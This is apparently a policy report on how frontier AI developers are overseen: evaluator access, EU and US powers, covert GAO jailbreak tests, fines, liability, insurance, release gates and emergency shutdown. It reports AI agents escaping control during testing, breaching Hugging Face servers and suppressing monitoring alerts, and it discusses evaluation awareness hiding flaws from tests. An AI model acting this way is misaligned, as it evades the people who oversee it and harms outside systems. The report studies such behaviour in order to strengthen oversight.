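In October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, accused the company of using a pretext. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that, according to Balesni, OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

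Korbak also said that OpenAI cited his contact with outside evaluators as the reason for firing him. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company had told him orally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he had done wrong or when. He added that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

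OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. In a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's sources, who said the alleged offense was sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization. OpenAI said the misconduct went further than that.

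Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI did not publish its findings, saying it generally keeps employment matters private, and the researchers say they never received the details. The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but in November OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors.

All three worked on safety, so they may well have counted as covered employees under SB 53. But the statute does not protect a disclosure to METR, even of a real danger, because METR is not the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Korbak might have a better case under his own theory of why he was dismissed than under the reason he says OpenAI gave him, because the statute protects warnings to managers about a specific and substantial danger. If he could show that such a warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear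 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list of people employees may report to. Developers would object that a careless employee could then hand over any trade secret and call it a safety concern. Legislators could allow reports only to evaluators who already work under a confidentiality agreement with the company, and only of information relevant to the risks those evaluators are assessing. Developers could do much of this without a law by putting in writing what their staff may tell evaluators.

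### What the European Commission can demand

In May 2026, the European Commission still depended on companies to offer access to their models. OpenAI had offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's position changed on August 2, when it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

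Under Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, the European Commission can now ask a developer for the documents that the EU AI Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, its AI Office can evaluate the developer's model. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives of the member states, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page. A warning from the Commission's independent scientific panel can prompt an evaluation.

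The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system while using it. They may ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer stop logging what the officials do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. That would prevent a company from studying the Commission's tests and preparing its next model to pass them. None of the assessors that OpenAI and Anthropic invited in 2026 announced terms this generous.

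The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work, and the developer can object to an expert but can't veto one. Before an appointment, officials must consider whether the expert has had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, but it raises doubts about METR and Apollo Research, which have both worked inside these companies, though it doesn't automatically exclude them. If the Commission applied the rule strictly, it would often have to choose between the most experienced evaluators and the most independent.

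So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright. The safety questions covered outside evaluation and monitoring models after release, and the Commission enclosed guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

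Lawyers describe the requests somewhat differently. Mätzler notes that they were titled "Simple request for information", which sounds optional. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls them legally binding and says that a developer of a general-purpose model risks a fine if it ignores one or answers misleadingly. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also describes the requests as binding and names OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients. Every company had replied by November.

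The replies did not give the Commission complete information. On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that it asked how many there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible, and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

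The main weakness of a written request is that the company itself answers it, and it can't hand over facts it hasn't discovered. A legal duty to answer truthfully makes a deliberate omission riskier, but officials have to suspect something before they can ask a precise question. They might learn about the missing 40 hours if they asked how long testers had spent attacking the filters, but if they asked only whether the company had followed its framework, a lawyer might find a way to say yes. Access to the model wouldn't show how long the testers had worked either, because the hours would be in the company's records.

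Another gap concerns unreleased models. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers models in testing at all. On the official's reading, Europe's strongest access power would begin only after the point when evidence would be most useful for prevention.

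Mondaq notes that the AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates products a developer has built on its own model. But most of the leading American laboratories are in California, where European officials can't enter a building without permission. State attorneys general can use subpoenas there, as Alabama's office did after the Hugging Face breach.

The AI Office may also lack the people to use its powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which Pour Demain, a policy organization, judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". Discussions are cheaper than evaluations and probably get more candid answers from engineers, but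 they work better when companies believe officials could carry out an evaluation if the discussions failed.

### Government laboratories

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have had much more access to unreleased models than the Commission has, but mostly by invitation. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. The Decoder reported that by May 2026 the British institute was the only public authority that had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview directly, because Anthropic had restricted the model to selected partners.

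A voluntary agreement gives a government no veto over a launch. If the government's testing institute finds something alarming a week beforehand, the company decides whether to wait. The institute may still persuade the company to delay, since few companies would want officials to say after a disaster that they had warned about it. But the institute has to weigh a public dispute against the risk of losing access to the company's next model, much as METR does.

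Testers who get access before release may still find flaws only afterward. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, so that CAISI's staff could learn how it was built. In 2025, they tested the released version and found two new vulnerabilities that, combined with another weakness, could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session. OpenAI's security measures at first led CAISI to believe that the flaws were useless to attackers, but the attack worked about half the time. The test was a success for government testing, and it also shows why testers need time, because a shorter test might have ended with CAISI's initial conclusion.

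The best argument for government laboratories is that they can use secret information. American law restricts most information about nuclear weapon design, so a private evaluator can't lawfully collect the correct answers to check a model's replies, but officials with security clearances can. Unlike nonprofits, these officials can also ask intelligence agencies which steps have been difficult in real weapons programs, which would help with questions such as Anthropic's CB-2 decision.

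Secrecy also limits how much assurance the public gets. A classified finding may lead a company to fix its model, but outsiders will see at most a sentence saying that the government tested it. They can't check the method or learn whether the company followed all the advice.

Politicians can also influence what a government laboratory studies and publishes. In 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and moved the institute away from questions of bias and free speech. The Trump administration gave the American institute its present name the same year. A more worrying example is a report that NIST finished but did not publish. It covered a two-day exercise in October 2024, organized with NIST, in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI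 vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays WIRED's reporting, says that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The sources were people familiar with the matter, and NIST's parent department declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too.

A government evaluator is independent of the developer but not of the ministers who fund it, and those ministers may want a domestic company to beat its competitors. Fixed terms for the institutes' directors and a legal duty to publish unclassified results by a set date would help. So would more staff, especially at CAISI, the smaller of the two.

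### Testing without notice

Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), used accounts that anyone could buy instead of asking developers for access. In spring 2026, it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about the tests. GAO published the results on November 18.

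GAO chose the four platforms because they were widely used. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario in which an attacker wanted to kill many people and two to a scenario involving economic damage from an attack on the power grid. All four initially resisted, for instance by refusing requests. Investigators got past each platform's safeguards and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours of testing per platform, according to MeriTalk (2026). GAO checked the resulting plans with experts and judged them largely viable. It withheld its prompts and methods and did not reveal which platform had produced which plan.

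A covert test is useful because the company can't prepare for it. GAO could be confident that it was testing the model customers used and that staff hadn't tightened the filters for the test. No company chose the investigators or edited their report, although the report includes the companies' written responses.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use them to compare the platforms. Even if an attempt of this kind worked only half the time, GAO would have had about a 6% chance of succeeding on all four platforms. The tests show that the safeguards can fail, which one success would have been enough to establish, but they provide little evidence of how often.

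It's harder to say how much the models helped. Anthropic pointed out that GAO had no comparison group using ordinary internet searches. GAO accepted that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside its scope, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports. OpenAI objected that the report did not always separate what ChatGPT supplied from what investigators added. The investigators had used outside sources and their own experience. Some of the models' information, including maps, was wrong. A person with less training might have got less from the same conversations or missed the mistakes.

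The companies also said they had improved their products since the spring. OpenAI ran the requests behind 325 responses through GPT-6 Astra and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. That may well be true, but nobody outside OpenAI checked the test. A second covert test would be more convincing, and GAO could run one after every major release if Congress paid for it. The audit lasted from December 2025 to October 2026, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026), so GAO would need a faster procedure.

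Covert testers can examine only what customers can access. GAO could not see internal models or training records, or whether any company's internal alerts had gone off during the tests. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing ended, and two removed parts of the chat histories. GAO could not determine whether those removals were safety measures or errors, but an auditor working inside the companies could probably have found out quickly.

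### Legal protection for independent researchers

A graduate student who tried the same thing would take more risk than a federal investigator. Most developers' terms of service forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, so the student could lose their account or, in principle, face a lawsuit. Some research might also fall under American laws against unauthorized computer access or breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Companies rarely sue researchers who act in good faith, but a university's lawyers may advise against a project when the law is unclear.

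In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two "safe harbors" for outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbor, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters more from day to day, because a suspended account ends a study immediately. A company could let universities or another independent body approve researchers, so that it couldn't quietly exclude its critics.

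Criminals could claim to be researchers too. To guard against this, companies could require registration before sensitive work, forbid tests that harm real people or systems, and make researchers report dangerous findings privately first. But registration removes some of the surprise that made GAO's tests useful, because the company may recognize the researcher's account. To prevent this, the independent body could hold the list of names and reveal one only after the company has flagged that researcher's account for misuse.

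American law only partly protects this work. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and it is unclear how far the policy covers tests of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. In 2024 the Copyright Office considered an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI and recommended against it, largely because the obstacles that researchers described came from companies' terms and account rules. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues also recommended safe harbors for outside evaluators. A statute could make them compulsory, so that a company couldn't withdraw its promise after an embarrassing result.

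## Who can act on a bad finding, and with what force?

A covert test or a whistleblower can show that a developer's filters fail, but someone still has to make the company respond. The possible consequences range from bad publicity to switching off the model, and different people control them. The table lists these consequences roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Consequence | Who can impose it in the US or EU | What triggers it |
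|---|---|---|
| Publication | Evaluators with publication rights, the GAO, government laboratories | A finding they are free to release |
| Duty to correct | The European Commission; a court, by injunction | A breach of the AI Act or a serious risk across the EU; a breach of other law that somebody proves in court |
| Fine | The European Commission; state attorneys general, through the courts | A breach of a legal duty, such as a duty to follow a published framework |
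| Civil liability | Courts, when a victim or a state sues | Harm, and proof that the company is legally responsible |
| Loss of insurance | Insurers | A renewal, a new exclusion or a misleading answer on an application |
| Refusal of release | Nobody in general; the US Commerce Department can restrict access through export controls | A national security concern |
| Emergency shutdown | Nobody under a law written for the purpose; the Commission can seek a model's withdrawal from the European market | A serious risk that milder measures would not contain |

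Publishing a bad finding works only to the extent that the company fears embarrassment. A duty to correct the problem is more useful, and Europe has the clearest version. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores the request risks a fine. California's SB 53 provides for penalties but has no equivalent power, so an attorney general who wants a company to change its conduct has to seek a court order under some other law.

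### How much would a fine deter?

The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. According to Kodama and Chen, a large developer can incur this fine by withholding a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework.

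A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue would face a maximum fine of $600 million in Europe, equal to about eleven days of revenue. California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would equal about 26 minutes of revenue.

Suppose the developer considers skipping the last 40 hours of its promised testing to release a week early. If the new model would bring in a tenth of that week's revenue, the early release is worth about $38 million. With a 10% chance that anyone finds out, the expected European fine is $60 million and the expected Californian fine is $100,000. On those figures, only the European fine deters the company. Even if detection were certain, California would have to prove about 38 separate violations to cancel the gain.

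The calculation overstates how much the European fine deters, because it assumes the maximum, which regulators rarely impose for a first offense. If a whole week's revenue depended on the new model, the chance of detection would have to exceed 64% for even the maximum fine to outweigh the gain. A company may also care more about beating a competitor than about a week of sales. But if better audits raised the chance of detection from 10% to 50%, the expected penalty would be five times as large, whatever the fine, without any change in the law.

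### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach of Hugging Face and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI agents. Other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. The Florida attorney general's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* announced the first of those suits.

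International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about how safely it developed and tested models, and by allowing agents to enter other organizations' systems without permission. The second is that unsafe testing was a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs any social value of such testing.

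Both are general legal claims that long predate frontier AI. California courts have accepted public nuisance claims against companies that promoted lead paint, but a case about escaped software agents that did limited financial damage is new. OpenAI will presumably argue that the state is suing over harm that mostly didn't happen.

Bonta wants the court to order safer testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. But a court could count differently. In a case about pelvic implants, California courts counted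 individual pieces of misleading marketing, and Johnson & Johnson ended up owing about $302 million.

An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money, since a judge can enforce it through contempt of court. Drafting one would be hard, because the judge would have to define safe testing with few legal standards to draw on.

OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on either claim.

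The suit also shows how much a state may still not know after using its legal powers. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office had served a subpoena in September and said OpenAI still hadn't answered its detailed questions. In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state says the company had supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information," along with blog posts and redacted messages. Some of the state's best material came from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, including its report in October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. Other developers may disclose less as a result.

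### Liability and insurance as prices

A company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to treat other people's losses as its own. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so a developer that was certain to pay would find it worthwhile to spend up to that amount each year on removing the risk, without the government having to tell it which tests to run.

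Insurance replaces the rare loss with a yearly premium. An insurer would charge this developer more than $10 million, to cover its own costs and profit. If better safeguards halved the chance of an accident, the insurer could charge roughly half as much. The developer would therefore pay for carelessness every year, even in years without an accident.

Insurers need to estimate the chance of a loss before they can price it. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers have no trusted third-party assessment on which to base a price for catastrophic AI risks. They expect independent verification to make a market for this insurance possible, so in their view audits have to come before insurance can have much effect.

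Underwriters now ask for more evidence about AI systems, including model cards, evaluation results, records of bias tests and procedures for human oversight. A lawyer interviewed in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) says that an insurer may later treat a company's description of its AI governance as a warranty and use it to deny a claim. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, says that insurers often price AI policies by simulating how frequently a system makes errors, and calls this a "de facto audit."

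These checks are much narrower than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. An insurer may learn from a simulation how often a customer service agent invents a refund policy, but not whether a developer hid a failed weapons test. Neither article describes an insurer refusing to cover a frontier developer until it passed an independent audit.

The venture capitalist David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen September's voluntary accord. If a company ignored a safety problem that staff had reported internally, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover the directors' personal liability. That could make directors read such reports more carefully, but it also gives managers a reason to discourage staff from writing them.

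Many insurers are excluding AI risk from their policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for commercial liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Some insurers want broader exclusions. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that WR Berkley proposed excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A blanket exclusion treats careful and careless companies alike, so it doesn't reward safety as risk-based premiums would. A developer that loses its cover can still release models, because neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act makes insurance a condition of release.

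### Where the price fails

The largest possible losses exceed what any developer or insurer could pay. For example, a company worth $100 billion might have a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. Its financial incentive to prevent the damage is therefore only a tenth of the expected harm.

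Insurance doesn't currently close that gap. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. The chief executive of Testudo, an AI insurer, said cover on the scale the largest developers want "just doesn't exist on planet Earth." In its registration statement, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warns prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

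Even moderate losses are a problem for insurers if many happen at once. Insurers normally rely on one customer's fire being unrelated to another's, but thousands of businesses use the same few AI models, and one fault could affect all of them within hours. An Aon executive cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's mistake.

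American nuclear law partly solves this problem. Each operator must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each reactor site, and all operators must contribute if an accident costs more. A similar pool for AI would raise the amount available to victims and give developers a reason to care about one another's safety. But with only a handful of contributors, it would still fall far short of $1 trillion. Some people in the industry want the government to cover the rest, but a free guarantee would weaken the incentive that liability is supposed to create.

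Victims also have to prove causation. If someone made a weapon with a chatbot's help, the victims' lawyers would need to show which model the attacker used and that its answers made a difference. The developer could reply that a search engine would have helped as much, which is close to what Anthropic said about the GAO's covert tests. The developer would also hold the conversation logs that might settle the question. A legislature could require developers to keep logs, or shift the burden of proof to a developer that had destroyed them.

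Compensation also comes only after the harm. That is tolerable for a fraudulent payment or a deleted database, where money can repair most of the damage, but money can't undo deaths from an engineered pathogen. This is the main reason to consider stopping some models before release.

### What a gate requires

A gate is a rule that keeps a product off the market until an examiner approves it. It needs a standard, an examiner competent to apply that standard, and a rule for what happens if the examiner runs out of time.

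Aviation has an unusually exact standard. A failure that would destroy a large airliner must be "extremely improbable," which regulators interpret as roughly once in a billion flight hours. The manufacturer supplies analyses, ground tests and flight tests, and the FAA or engineers acting for it check them against each requirement. An application for a large airliner is valid for five years. If the work takes longer, the manufacturer must reapply or seek an extension, and may have to meet newer rules. The process fails if the examiner doesn't understand the design, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

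A 1938 American law, passed after poisonings the previous year, required companies to show that new drugs were safe, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide. She repeatedly found it incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The application was still pending when doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress changed the law so that a drug could not go on sale until the FDA had explicitly approved it.

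The FDA's reviews later became notoriously slow. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it has agreed to target dates, typically about ten months for an ordinary application. If it misses a date, the drug stays off the market.

OpenAI's June blueprint for federal legislation is weaker than the 1938 drug law. CAISI, the US government's testing center, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If it missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) concludes that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to carry it out.

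For example, if five developers each make a major release every 110 days, CAISI would receive about 17 models a year. If it had enough staff for only ten thorough evaluations a year, the other seven would go through because the time for review had run out. Those seven wouldn't necessarily be the safest, and a developer with a doubtful model could submit it when the examiners were busiest. A government that disliked the rule could weaken it without a vote in Congress by leaving CAISI posts unfilled.

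If a missed deadline instead kept every model off the market, an understaffed office could hold up harmless products for months, and developers would have no remedy. Khan suggests a time-limited extension in place of automatic permission, which seems a reasonable compromise if combined with fees from developers to pay for examiners. She notes that a House draft implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and that expert staff and secure facilities for classified work would be harder to get than ordinary computing power.

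The larger difficulty for AI is setting the standard. Nobody can state a model's chance of causing a catastrophe with nearly the precision of aircraft engineering, and METR's attempts to measure GPT-5.6 Sol produced estimates from 11 hours to more than 270. An examiner could begin with more definite conditions, for instance by refusing release if the promised tests had not taken place or if attackers had found a reusable way past the filters on weapons questions.

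### Approval beforehand or intervention afterward?

Intervening after release means acting on better evidence, because millions of users find faults that a few examiners miss. A developer can also often change a filter within hours, whereas the FAA's 2019 grounding of the 737 MAX after two crashes lasted 20 months. Intervening later also avoids delaying the many models that would have caused no serious harm.

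Mistaken refusals could be common even with a good examiner, because few models are likely to be catastrophic. Suppose that 2 models in 100 are too dangerous to release, and that the examiner stops 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. It would stop about two dangerous models and ten safe ones, so roughly five refusals in six would be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm from delay compares with the harm prevented. Delaying ten useful products by a month may be justified if it stops two that would help people commit mass murder, but it wouldn't be if the danger were only rude answers or spreadsheet errors.

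This favors requiring prior approval only where a single failure could be irreversible, and using correction, fines and liability for other risks. To prevent incidents like the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test, developers would need approval before high-risk testing or internal use.

The US government briefly blocked some access to two frontier models in June 2026, although Congress had not designed a system for doing so. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, according to the government,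 a partner company had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the flaw narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

The controls ended on June 30. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but neither side explained what had changed technically. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* adds that Lutnick attached conditions and that the politics behind the reversal remained unclear. The order showed that the government could get a model taken offline quickly. But without a published standard, outsiders couldn't judge whether the original danger was serious or whether anyone had fixed it.

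The political objection to gates therefore has some basis in practice. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nothing shows that this dispute influenced the June order, but a company in Anthropic's position could reasonably wonder whether it did. In the same month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. In CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Sam Altman accepts the case for extensive safety testing but objects to the government "picking the customers."

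### Shutting down a running system

An emergency power raises the same worries more strongly, because officials would use it quickly and with incomplete evidence. According to CalMatters, the experts Governor Newsom convened would reserve it for companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system. Wherever a legislature draws that line, it has to settle four design questions.

**How much evidence officials need.** Officials who must prove that a catastrophe is coming will usually act too late, but if suspicion is enough, they can close a business on a rumor. The evidence required can therefore rise with the length of the order. American federal courts already work this way when they issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. Such an order normally expires after 14 days. An agency might likewise halt an AI agent for a few days on reasonable evidence of imminent serious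 harm, but need much stronger proof to extend the halt.

Before withdrawing a whole model, officials might take a less restrictive measure, such as suspending one customer's account, disabling a tool, pausing a training run or restoring an older version. The June order shows how easily an order can affect more people than it names. It named only foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Businesses that had built the models into their software lost access, although they could switch to older Claude models. A hospital may not be able to change models safely overnight, so emergency plans should include a tested substitute.

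A court would usually have to review an emergency order after it took effect. A hearing within days, written reasons and a judge who can see classified evidence would all make abuse harder. Review also protects officials who acted properly, because a company can less easily dismiss a judge's finding as political.

A developer may not be able to carry out an order to stop a model on its own. It can stop serving the model from its own computers, but copies may also be running at cloud companies, and an agent may have started programs somewhere else. In July, OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and stopping the model at OpenAI would not by itself have removed that code. The developer needs an up-to-date list of where every copy runs, contacts at each cloud company, controls that the agents can't alter, and regular practice. Independent controls are especially important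 because OpenAI's agents were reportedly able to suppress monitoring alerts.

A bad finding is hardest to act on when a model's weights are openly published, because anyone can download them and no official or developer can switch off every copy. An order could make large hosting sites and cloud companies remove the model, but it wouldn't reach copies on private computers or in countries that ignored the order. Khan notes that the developer also can't observe incidents once the weights are public.

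Refusal can fully work for open-weight models only before they are released. But the case against refusing is also stronger for these models, because open weights let independent researchers study a model without asking its developer and let small companies avoid depending on a few suppliers. Strict American rules might also send users to foreign models, and critics of the June order complained that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. Sensible rules for approving the release of open weights would therefore focus on a few irreversible dangers and require testing the model with its safeguards removed, since anyone who downloads it can remove them.

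## Do more layers give more assurance?

If tests, audits and incident reports have worked, officials should rarely need an emergency shutdown. Any of those can fail, so most proposals for AI assurance combine several layers, each able to catch what another misses. Safety engineers call this defense in depth. The psychologist James Reason pictured each protection as a slice of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening only when the holes in all the slices line up.

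Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection gained by combining safety techniques depends on whether the techniques fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same conditions, the risk is still 10%, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai checked seven methods of making AI systems safe against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of their weaknesses. They did not examine evaluations or audits, but the same reasoning applies to both.

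### What a shared blind spot does to the numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw. The developer, an outside evaluator and an auditor each test for it, and each test misses it 30% of the time.

| Layers | Chance that all miss, if misses are independent | Chance that all miss, if tests share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 30% | 30% |
| Two tests | 9% | About 21% |
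| Three tests | 2.7% | About 20% |
| Two tests and one source of a different kind, which also misses 30% | 2.7% | About 6% |

The shared blind spot here is evaluation awareness, which can make a model behave differently under test. In 20 cases out of 100, it hides the flaw from every test. In the other 80, each test misses the flaw one time in eight, so a single test misses 30 cases in total. Adding a second test reduces the total to about 21, because both tests miss the flaw in only about one of those 80 cases. Further tests would still miss the first 20.

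A source that doesn't depend on testing, such as an employee who saw what training rewarded or records of the model's ordinary work inside the company, can catch some of those 20 cases. Even if this source missed the flaw nine times in ten, adding it to two tests would lower the figure to about 19%, which no number of extra tests could do. In research, Dung and Mai would similarly often favor a less reliable technique over a better one that fails when the others do.

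Timing also matters. If the different source is incident reporting, the 6% includes flaws that were discovered only because they hurt somebody, and the chance of missing the flaw before release is still about 21%. A report can prevent a second accident. That helps a lot if the first accident deleted a database, but much less if it caused an epidemic.

### What else layers can have in common

Separate organizations can share a weakness without knowing it. An auditor and a regulator may both rely on logs that the company's agents have altered. Three evaluators who judge a model against the same lenient threshold will probably all pass it.

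They may also use the same AI tools. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face breach, and a second team using Sol might have overlooked the same things. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. A majority vote among five of them improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Writing code isn't the same as reviewing a safety case, so the size of the effect may differ, but using a different company's model is a weaker safeguard than it might seem.

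Nobody can yet replace the invented 20% and 30% with real figures. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) points out that the chance of failure is harder to assess for AI safety measures than for nuclear ones, and that AI systems fail in more varied ways. Researchers could learn something by planting known flaws in experimental models and recording which layers find them, although real flaws might be harder to find.

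### Jobs that extra audits can't do

Detection is only part of assurance. The table compares the main layers with the four jobs of a complete regime.

| Layer | Set a standard | Obtain evidence | Judge the evidence | Act on the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own evaluations | Only for itself | Yes | Yes, about its own product | Yes, if its managers choose to |
| Outside evaluations | No | Yes, within the agreed access | Yes | Only by reporting or publishing |
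| Audits | No; they apply an existing one | Yes, including private records | Yes | Only by reporting or refusing a clean opinion |
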